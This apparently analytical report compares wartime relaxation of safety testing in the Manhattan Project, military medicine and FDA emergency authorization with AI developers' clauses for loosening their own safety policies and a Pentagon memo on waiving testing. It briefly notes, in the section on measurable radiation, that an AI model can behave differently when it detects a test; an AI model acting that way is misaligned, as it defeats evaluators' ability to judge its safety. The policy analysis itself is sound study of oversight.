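The Manhattan Project only partly followed a pattern of keeping its limits where an injury would have stopped production and relaxing them where harm would come later, stay secret or fall on outsiders. Trinity and the injections fit this pattern well. The plutonium limit fits less well, because the doctors tightened it even though cancer among the workers would have appeared long after the war. The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin do not fit at all, because the hazard was immediate and threatened the people the project most needed.

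A better explanation for the difference between the workers and the ranchers is that the workers had someone to speak for them. Seaborg raised the alarm about people he was responsible for, and Hempelmann kept a list of their test results. The Ratliffs were not on the planners' maps. Fear of lawsuits gave outsiders some protection by helping to persuade Groves to accept monitoring, but after the injections it became a reason to hide what had happened. These are only a few episodes, most of them from one project, so they can suggest what to look for in another war but not predict what would happen.

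If AI developers behaved similarly, they would be most likely to keep the checks that protect their own staff and systems, such as tests run before internal deployment. They would be more likely to cut tests for harm to people who have no say in the decision, such as the possible victims of a biological weapon.

But the comparison is limited because radiation can be measured. A film badge or a detector can show roughly how much someone has received, and Oppenheimer knew how much he was approving. AI testers have no comparable measure of danger, and an AI model, unlike plutonium, can behave differently when it detects a test. A wartime AI company might therefore exceed its own limits without knowing it.

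Radiation harm was also mostly local. Warren could map the fallout and recommend a safe distance, but distance gives no protection from a model whose weights have been stolen and copied. Groves could expect the worst of the fallout to land on other people. A country's leaders could not expect the same if they released a dangerous model, so they have a stronger reason for caution if they believe the danger is real. In that respect, the risk from AI is closer to the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists studied before Trinity.

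## Penicillin, military vaccines and emergency drug authorization

The Manhattan Project's doctors set safety limits in secret and reported to a general whose goal was to build a bomb. For medicines, the US government has tried to decide in advance who may allow an incompletely tested product in an emergency, and on what terms. An emergency authorization allows a product to be used on less evidence than normal approval requires, but it has conditions and can be withdrawn. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, first issued one in 2005. Some of the rules exist because looser arrangements went wrong in earlier wars.

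### Wartime penicillin

When the United States entered the Second World War, doctors had given penicillin to very few people. Howard Florey's team at Oxford first tested whether people could tolerate it by giving it to a woman dying of breast cancer, and she had a severe reaction. Florey blamed impurities from the mould broth. Two patients in American tests in late 1940 and early 1941 had similar reactions, although the drug also had a dramatic effect on infections. If Florey was right, the danger depended mainly on how well the maker purified each batch.

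Penicillin was also scarce. Through the winter of 1942, American manufacturers made only enough for about 50 patients, according to *20th Century Seer*, a wartime TIME article. Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor, chaired the committee that rationed the civilian supply. From June 1943 it sent penicillin to 22 groups of doctors around the country, who reported back on their patients. Rationing therefore also served as a clinical study, though without a control group, and the committee published results for 500 patients that August. The army ran its own trials on wounded soldiers in Utah and New York, according to the biographical article *Alexander Fleming*.

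Penicillin output then grew more than 300-fold in two years, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. MIT Technology Review puts the 1945 figure slightly lower, at just over 6,800 billion. The army took 85% of the 1944 supply. A dose cost $20 in July 1943 and 55 cents three years later, according to USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*.

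Testing grew along with production. In September 1943 the FDA began asking manufacturers for a sample of every batch. The request was informal, but the armed forces made FDA inspection a condition of purchase. Technicians tested whether each sample stopped bacteria from growing, caused fever in rabbits, or poisoned mice.

The U.S. Congress (1945) made this programme compulsory on July 6, 1945, while the country was still at war with Japan. Manufacturers could sell penicillin only from batches with the strength, quality and purity needed to "adequately insure safety and efficacy of use". This was stricter than the general drug law, which did not require proof that a medicine worked until 1962. Congress also told the regulator to choose tests that gave results as quickly as their purpose allowed.

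Penicillin shows that war does not always weaken testing, but the conditions were favourable. The main customer was the army, whose soldiers would suffer from a bad batch, and laboratory tests took only a few days, a short time compared with growing the mould. Emergency rules can also be hard to end, even when they make testing stricter. The FDA had told manufacturers that certification would be temporary, but it went on certifying antibiotics until 1982, and Congress repealed the law only in 1997.

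### The yellow fever vaccine

The army was less careful with its yellow fever vaccine. Its makers stabilized some lots with human serum, the liquid part of blood, and some of that serum carried hepatitis B, a liver virus that nobody could yet test for. In 1942, about 50,000 American soldiers developed jaundice 14 to 15 weeks after vaccination and went to army hospitals, according to *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses*.

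The full extent of the infection became clear only decades later. For *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987), researchers interviewed and tested 597 veterans. They found hepatitis B antibodies in 97% of those who had received the suspect vaccine and become jaundiced, 76% of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13% of those who had received a newer vaccine without serum. They concluded that the suspect vaccine may have infected about 330,000 people. Only one veteran still carried the virus, so chronic infection was rare, but that was luck that nobody could have predicted in 1942.

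A systematic review, *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (2013), argues that the authorities could have avoided the epidemic by reading the medical literature, which described hepatitis after vaccination as early as 1885. That may be a little harsh, since the 1885 outbreak followed a smallpox vaccine and the connection is easier to see in hindsight. But jaundice after yellow fever vaccination in England and Brazil was a closer warning, and *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944) has sections on both.

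Once soldiers fell ill, the army's surgeon general investigated quickly and ordered an end to the use of human serum. The order protected later recruits but could not help men already injected who were not yet ill. Batch testing like the FDA's later testing of penicillin would not have helped either, because measuring a rabbit's temperature does not detect hepatitis B.

### Drugs without consent in the Gulf War

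By 1990, anyone giving Americans an unapproved drug generally needed their informed consent. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, the Pentagon wanted to give troops two products that the FDA had not approved for the purpose: pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet to take before exposure to the nerve gas soman, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The Pentagon argued that it could not let individual soldiers refuse in combat, because a refusal could endanger other people and the mission.

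The Pentagon could have claimed that Congress never meant drug law to cover chemical warfare, and written its own rules. *The History of the Interim Rule* suggests that the Pentagon went to the FDA partly because it wanted a civilian agency to ratify the decision. The rule the FDA issued in December 1990 was fairly cautious on paper. The FDA's commissioner could waive consent for one product at a time, if an ethics board approved and no satisfactory alternative existed. Each waiver would expire after a year or when the military operation ended, whichever came first.

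Public Citizen, an advocacy group, sued on behalf of an anonymous soldier on January 11, 1991, six days before the air war began. A district court dismissed the case, *Doe v. Sullivan*, within three weeks. After the six-week war had ended, an appeals court held that judges could review the rule but that the FDA had acted within its authority.

The Pentagon did not keep to the conditions. According to the FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), it did not give every soldier the information sheet it had promised about pyridostigmine, and some soldiers took the wrong amount or ignored the order to take it. It did not report side effects promptly or label the tablets as agreed. It also did not record each dose of the botulinum vaccine in the soldier's permanent immunization record, although its own plan required this. One military ethics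 board had recommended asking for consent before giving the vaccine. A different board then approved its use without consent, and the FDA could not tell whether the second board knew about the first.

Public Citizen also argued that the information sheet was misleading, because pyridostigmine might weaken the protection that antidotes gave against two other nerve gases, sarin and VX. The group represented the soldier in the lawsuit, so this is one side's account. The lack of records made later disputes about the drug's effects harder to settle. The FDA approved pyridostigmine against soman in 2003, relying on animal experiments because exposing people to the gas would have been unethical.

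The FDA sent the Pentagon its findings in 1997, more than six years after the war. The FDA had relied on the armed forces to meet the conditions and report on their own compliance when they had more urgent work.

In 1998, Congress gave the President the power to waive consent. The FDA then wrote stricter criteria, including training for medical staff, better records and at least three members from outside government on the ethics board. But the President may also waive consent on the grounds that obtaining it would not be in the interests of national security, and the law sets no criteria for that judgement.

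### How emergency authorization works

In November 2003 Congress created a separate route for unapproved products, at first only for military emergencies. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to attacks at home and threats to public health. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* now sets out roughly the following steps:

1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The defense secretary does this for threats to the armed forces, the homeland security secretary for attacks at home, and the health secretary for public health. A formal finding that some agent is a "material threat" can also start the process.
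2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use, and publishes the declaration.
3. The FDA, acting for the health secretary, considers the product. It must conclude that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that it is reasonable to believe the product may be effective, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available.
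4. The FDA attaches conditions. For an unapproved product, these include telling patients about the risks and their option to refuse, and reporting side effects. The FDA can also restrict who distributes the product and require the collection of more data.
5. The FDA reviews the authorization periodically. It can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria or if public safety requires. Otherwise the authorization lasts until the declaration ends.

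The emergency standard, "may be effective", is much lower than the standard for normal approval, which requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies. The required conditions apply only as far as practicable, and the law leaves decisions to officials' discretion, which makes those decisions hard to challenge in court. A separate law allows the President to take away soldiers' option to refuse. However, an authorization only permits a product's use and cannot force a company to supply anything.

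The first authorization, in January 2005, was for an anthrax vaccine. A federal judge had barred the Pentagon from requiring troops to take it, ruling that the FDA had not followed proper procedure when it found that the vaccine worked against inhaled anthrax. The authorization let vaccination resume as long as troops could refuse without punishment. American forces were not under anthrax attack at the time, and the Pentagon had found only a significant potential for one. If a similar law covered AI, a blockade of Taiwan would probably meet that standard long before any fighting. The anthrax authorization lapsed after a year, by which time the FDA had completed the normal procedure.

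A declaration used to expire after a year unless the health secretary renewed it, but Congress removed the automatic expiry in 2013. After a year, the health secretary must now explain to the manufacturer in writing what is delaying normal approval.

The Pentagon was frustrated that it could not get freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry without refrigeration to treat heavy bleeding, and Congress considered letting it authorize unapproved products itself. Instead, a law passed in December 2017 left the decision with the health secretary but widened the grounds for emergency authorization. Those grounds now include any agent that poses an imminent and specific risk to soldiers' lives. After a military request, the secretary has 45 days to decide whether to make a declaration. The FDA authorized a French-made plasma the following July. The 45-day limit is quick for a regulator, but a six-week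 war over Taiwan would end before the deadline.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the Covid-19 vaccines

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some patients hospitalized with Covid-19. The agency relied on laboratory results and a few small clinical reports, and President Trump had promoted the drug. Eleven weeks later, on June 15, the FDA revoked the authorization, concluding that the drug was unlikely to work and could cause serious heart problems.

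The most important evidence came from RECOVERY, a large randomized trial in Britain. Of the patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received usual care. American hospitals had been giving the drug under the authorization, but they had no control group, so their experience could not have settled whether it worked. Revocation therefore worked because British researchers were running a randomized trial at the same time.

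The vaccines followed a different course. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money. It ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, for example, and the FDA never authorized that vaccine. Meanwhile the final trials kept their normal size, with about 30,000 participants for Moderna's vaccine and 44,000 for Pfizer's. (Pfizer paid for its own development but had a large advance order.)

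In October the FDA asked that at least half of trial participants be followed for at least two months after their last dose. Trump complained publicly that this would make it harder to have a vaccine before the November election. The FDA kept the requirement and authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. The manufacturers had made the pressure easier to resist by pledging in September, as a group of nine competing companies, not to apply for authorization until a full-scale trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

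Even large trials miss rare harms. If 22,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule that applies to tests of AI agents gives an upper bound of about 1 in 7,000 on that side effect's rate. In April 2021 US agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder in more than 6.8 million doses, a rate too low for any trial of that size to measure. They found the cases because the authorization required people to report side effects. Two months of follow-up can also miss slow harms, such as jaundice from the 1942 yellow fever vaccine, which typically took more than three months to appear.

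The emergency went on for years. RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025) reported that the FDA revoked the emergency authorizations of the Moderna, Pfizer and Novavax vaccines on August 27, 2025, and approved them for people at higher risk. But the declaration covering drugs and biological products dates from March 27, 2020 and does not end until June 29, 2027, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The declarations for medical devices end on December 26, 2026. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) explains that the transition periods are meant to give manufacturers time to prepare, and that manufacturers must seek normal approval if they want to keep their products on the market. If the declarations had carried a fixed expiry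 date, officials would have had to justify each extension.

### Could an AI model have an emergency authorization?

Five features of emergency drug authorization make emergency use safer: a declared emergency, conditions on use, an expiry date, data collection and the possibility of revocation. The number of these safeguards that could apply to an AI model depends mostly on who holds its weights.

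| Feature | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on a classified military network | Published or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Works as for a drug | Works, though officials may keep the details secret | Governs the first release at most |
| Conditions on use | The developer can enforce them | The military must enforce them on itself | Nobody can enforce them |
| Expiry date | Access can end automatically | Depends on the military complying | No effect |
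| Data collection | The developer can monitor use | Depends on the military sharing its records | Very little |
| Revocation | Stops further use at once | Requires the military to remove the model | Impossible |

Revoking authorization could be faster for a model on the developer's own servers than for a drug, since nobody has to collect tablets from hospitals. This is true only while the weights stay on those servers, so an emergency authorization for AI would need to require security for the weights from the first day. The military would be supervising its own copy while at war, as it did with the Gulf War drugs. An outside inspector with the necessary security clearance could help, if the armed forces let that person see the records during the war.

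Even instant revocation would only prevent further harm, just as withdrawing a contaminated vaccine could not help the soldiers who had already received it. People who had used the model to learn how to make a pathogen would still know how, and software it had written would still be running on other people's computers. Only stronger testing before release can prevent such harms, so it makes sense to relax the tests for them last.

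The FDA's requirement that there be no adequate alternative would carry over well to frontier AI. At the recent pace of releases, a fully tested model only a few months old would usually be available, and the developer or the military would have to explain why it was not good enough. They might answer that a model is adequate only if it matches China's best. The requirement would then rarely prevent an authorization, because either side could always claim to be behind.

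Weighing benefits against risks would be harder. A patient who takes an unproven drug in an emergency bears most of the risk, stands to benefit and can usually refuse, but the victims of a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would have had no choice about the risk. Officials applying an AI version of the test would have to count the risk to outsiders explicitly. The Manhattan Project's treatment of the ranchers near Trinity suggests that an agency focused on winning a war might not do so.

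Operation Warp Speed saved much of its time by manufacturing vaccines during the trials. The same approach would save less time for AI, because copying a finished model takes very little time. A government could still use the testing period to prepare secure servers, connect the model to military systems and train the people who will use it. It could also prepare for several models, as Warp Speed did with vaccines, and accept that money would be wasted on those that failed their tests.

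A more basic difficulty is that an emergency authorization relaxes an existing rule, and no US agency has to approve a frontier model before release, as the FDA does a new drug. (The EU's AI Act does include an emergency derogation from its checks.) Creating an emergency procedure for AI in the United States would therefore add a check, unless officials treated it as permission to skip the voluntary tests that companies do now. The procedure would also have to exist before the war. The FDA could judge Covid-19 vaccines in months because it already had trial standards, experienced reviewers and a system for reporting side effects. An agency that had to develop the equivalents for AI during a blockade would probably rely on whatever information the developer gave it.

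## Clauses that let developers loosen their own safety policies

Much of the testing that a war could disrupt depends on policies developers wrote for themselves. A developer can relax such a policy by using a clause written for that purpose, amending the policy, or ignoring it. The clauses record what the companies decided in peacetime would justify lower standards. Most of them concern reckless competitors and do not mention war, but a war over Taiwan would give American companies a competitor they distrusted and could not inspect.

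### Anthropic's emergency clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level of capability. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause.

The exception was in a sub-point about how Anthropic would update the policy. In an "extreme emergency", the company could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone intervened, and where AI would help in stopping it. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities, and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

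A war over Taiwan would not obviously qualify as the emergency Anthropic described, which was another actor's AI development. An invasion would not be enough without evidence that China's AI was about to cause a global catastrophe. But Anthropic gave the rogue state only as an example and would have decided for itself what else counted.

In footnote 5 of the same document, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI. A model could move to a lower safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' models supplied that information. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

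### How competitors became a reason

By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had removed the emergency clause from its policy and added a footnote about competitors. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the marginal-risk argument, the claim that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

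Anthropic's published list of changes omits both the deletion and the addition. Both probably date from version 2.0 in October 2024, because that version changed much of the policy and Anthropic described the next two as minor updates. Anyone who relied on the list would have missed that the company had reversed its position on competitors.

Under the emergency clause, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help stop a catastrophe, whereas the footnote let it loosen them because someone else had already made the world dangerous, whether or not its own model would help. The footnote also set a lower bar, because a competitor only had to be "on track" to pass a threshold, and Anthropic did not have to consult the government first.

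### Version 3 and the three scenarios

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, leaving much less to loosen. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two standards differ most for the most dangerous models, such as one that could replace the few experts able to design a new biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic's own plans still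 include substantive commitments, such as a promise to keep its existing protections against known biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, with no condition about competitors.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that government had moved slowly and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Anthropic warned that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models. It cited RAND, a research organization, which had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

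Appendix A of the policy lists three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
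- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a reckless competitor close behind, and an American company would probably see a Chinese laboratory that way in a war. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

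"Highly capable" means a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed the threshold. But the first scenario also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the appendix could soon matter.

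Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and any decisions that follow from it. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, must also approve the report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, and explain how much the comparison affected the decision, what the benefits are and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

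This is a real check because people other than the executives have to agree, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody must decide that the argument played a "major" role, and the officer who interprets the policy is one of the two people whose authority the extra approval would limit. Second, the board can amend the policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove the requirement for the trust's approval without that approval.

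### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI placed its competitor clause in the main text of its Preparedness Framework, as section 4.3. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also:

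- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition would stop companies that follow the rule from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not use the same rule to lower its own, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's. However, the company with the weakest safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

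OpenAI can also take competitors into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. This step doesn't require OpenAI to confirm or announce anything about a rival. Openly reducing the required safeguards would presumably still fall under section 4.3, but a generous reading of "sufficient" might not.

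The wording may have changed since 2025. OpenAI said that year that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, and GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's and the EU's rules. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce that risk. Ignoring this document would carry a legal risk in California, but OpenAI still judges how much risk is acceptable.

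Section 4.3 and Anthropic's 2025 footnote let a developer accept more risk by loosening its safeguards, but neither gives it permission to skip capability evaluations. Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause was broader, because "these restrictions" could include the tests and pauses as well.

### When the marginal-risk argument works

The marginal-risk argument is most convincing for misuse. If a terrorist can already use a rival's model without safeguards to design a weapon, a second such model of similar ability adds little risk. But if only the Chinese armed forces can use a Chinese model, an American company that released a similar one to the public without safeguards would create a new danger.

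The argument is much weaker for accident risk, which includes harm from a model pursuing aims its developers did not want. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing an accidental catastrophe, and a second model has the same chance, independently of the first. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. If five developers release such models, the chance rises to 4.9%, although each developer could say it had added only about one percentage point. Models that share a flaw might fail in the same circumstances, which would make the increase smaller, but a developer would have to show this before calling its own contribution negligible.

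In a war, the more natural argument for releasing an American model early would be that the United States needed it to avoid losing. Anthropic's current policy allows this kind of argument because the company weighs benefits against risks. OpenAI's section 4.3 does not, because it requires that overall risk not meaningfully rise, and a military advantage would not satisfy that condition.

### Trusted customers and other developers

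A developer may not need any of these clauses to give the armed forces a less restricted model. Anthropic's current protections against biological weapons already allow exemptions from its filters for trusted users. The 2025 version of the policy required Anthropic to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, would provide equivalent assurance. OpenAI likewise accepts, as one possible argument for safety, that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. These provisions deal only with misuse. They are separate from the limits on what customers may do with a model, which were at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

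Four other American developers wrote comparable ideas into the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind said it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones. Microsoft considered how much a model added to what people could already do with existing tools, including models with published weights. Meta reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. xAI planned to vary access by customer and might offer full functions only to trusted parties, including government agencies. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 wording is better evidence of how the companies reasoned than of their current commitments.

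### A test case

Suppose that in the first week of a blockade, US intelligence suggests that a Chinese laboratory will deploy a model comparable to the best American ones, for military use, within a month. Nobody can confirm this. An American developer wants to release a new model now, although its safeguards still need four weeks of work.

| Policy | Provision | Is the intelligence enough? | Who decides | What the developer must publish |
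|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Emergency clause | Probably not, without signs of an imminent global catastrophe | The board, after consulting the trust and the government | Its case for loosening, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Footnote on competitors | Possibly, if the Chinese model seemed to lack equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust | The new policy, and the overall level of risk |
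| Anthropic, 2026 | Marginal-risk analysis and Appendix A | Possibly, because the policy sets no standard of proof for a rival's progress | Two executives, or also the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | A risk report, with redactions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Section 4.3 | No | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger |

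OpenAI's policy is the clearest on this point. Section 4.3 applies to a release that has already happened, and this one is only forecast. Even if it happened, OpenAI would have to know what safeguards the Chinese armed forces used to show that its own were better. Those safeguards could be strong, since a military model on a closed network with vetted users may be harder for criminals to misuse than any public chatbot.

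For the same reason, Anthropic would have had trouble using its 2025 footnote. The intelligence indicates that China will have a capable model, but not that China will handle it carelessly. An American executive who learns of the model might readily assume carelessness too, especially during a blockade.

Under the current policy, the intelligence would mainly affect Appendix A. The duty in the first scenario requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, which an unconfirmed warning could easily cause. The second scenario would not apply either, because it requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, and a Chinese laboratory working for the military would be unlikely to supply it.

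Anthropic could also release the model and disclose the unfinished safeguards in its next risk report. Its policy says the company should try hard to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes do not significantly increase risk. The policy does not define "temporary", and the company could plausibly apply the word to anything it did in a six-week war.

Among the other developers' 2025 frameworks, the intelligence would probably matter most under Google DeepMind's, because it would cast doubt on whether everyone was taking similar precautions. It should matter less under Microsoft's or Meta's, because a model unavailable to the public does not change what people can already do.

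If no clause applied, a developer could amend its policy. Even in peacetime, a developer can narrow a requirement shortly before having to meet it, without claiming an emergency. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it first used that set of safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that the models in question did not warrant such protection, which may well be right.

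### Whether secrecy would defeat disclosure

A government that shared such intelligence would almost certainly classify it. OpenAI could still announce that it had lowered its safeguards, but it could not publish the evidence that they remained stronger than China's. Publishing that evidence is a condition of section 4.3, so OpenAI could not use the clause if it kept to the text.

Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, accepts national security restrictions as a reason for redacting a risk report, so the company could withhold the most important evidence and still comply by noting the redaction. But few of the 200 or more employees who receive unredacted reports would be likely to hold the necessary security clearance. Board members and trustees might also lack it, and would then have to approve a marginal-risk argument from a summary.

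The policy requires a full external review when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. But reviewers must also keep national security matters confidential, and Anthropic can withhold what the law forbids it to share. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so in this example their comments could come a month after the release.

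This arrangement has been tried in peacetime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on evidence it could not show them.

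The review was useful despite the redactions. In its public risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

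So a company and an outside evaluator could not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold, even with extensive access to internal data. They would know far less about a secret Chinese model. A developer that relied on a claim about such a model would mostly be trusting the intelligence agencies, and the public would have to trust both the agencies and the developer.

### Honest limits or empty promises

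There is a good case that these clauses are honest. A company that promised to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did might abandon the promise in a war, and nobody would know in advance what would lead it to do so. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A clause with conditions can also give employees and outsiders terms to hold the company to, which a hurried amendment would not.

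People want safety commitments mainly for times when they are hard to keep, such as when a competitor is reckless. The company that decides whether a rival is close also gains commercially from deciding that it is. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others to justify loosening its own policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's argument that a leading company can pull the others up to its own standards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replies that this also draws them into a race to build more powerful AI, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

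Anthropic's recent behaviour is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident forced the delay. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April 2026, the company has stated that it remains free to pause even when its policy does not require it.

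The same freedom allows it not to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing down enough to proceed safely, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In peacetime, a company can pursue both aims if it believes the United States has a comfortable lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A warning that China was a month from catching up would undermine that belief, and a company with no firm commitment would then have to choose between the two aims under pressure.

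The clauses differ, and not all of them are empty. OpenAI's section 4.3 rules out the test case, so the company would clearly have broken its commitment if it went ahead anyway. Anthropic's current policy is more open about what the company will not promise and requires more explanation and wider approval, but it would be hard to identify a wartime decision that violated it. Unlike an emergency drug authorization, neither provision expires when the emergency ends, so a developer that had lowered its safeguards would not have to restore them after the war.

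Developers could improve these policies before a war without making promises they would not keep. A developer could specify what evidence about a rival would justify loosening its standards, and set a date for restoring them. It could also arrange for a reviewer with a security clearance to see the intelligence. Like METR, the reviewer might be unable to publish the evidence but could say whether it supported the company's decision.

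## Government waivers and national-security exemptions from testing rules

Governments have testing rules of their own, and most of these rules have gaps that matter in a war. A waiver is an authorized official's decision to excuse someone from a rule in a particular case. An exemption is a class of uses or users that a rule never covered. Because someone has to sign a waiver, there is normally a record of the name, the date and perhaps the reason. An exempt use leaves no such record, and a government at war could allow it without relaxing any rule.

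### The Pentagon's January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In a memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other subjective questions "as if we were at war". He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification, along with the security approvals that let a system run on a military network. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. (The memo also orders "any lawful use" terms into contracts, but these concern what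 a developer may forbid, not what anyone must test.)

The 30 days start at public release, when the developer has normally finished its main tests. The target therefore shortens the time the armed forces have to learn how a model behaves with their own data, tools and networks, but not the testing at OpenAI or Anthropic. Thirty days is long enough for an automated test but too short for an eight-week study of how officers use the model's advice.

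Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in a speech at SpaceX, called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" that could take obstacles to the deputy secretary. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers, set an end date for them or report them to Congress. No public record shows which requirements, if any, the board has waived. It may have spent its time on data sharing and hiring, which are also on Hegseth's list, so its existence is stronger evidence that the department is willing to waive testing rules than that it has done so.

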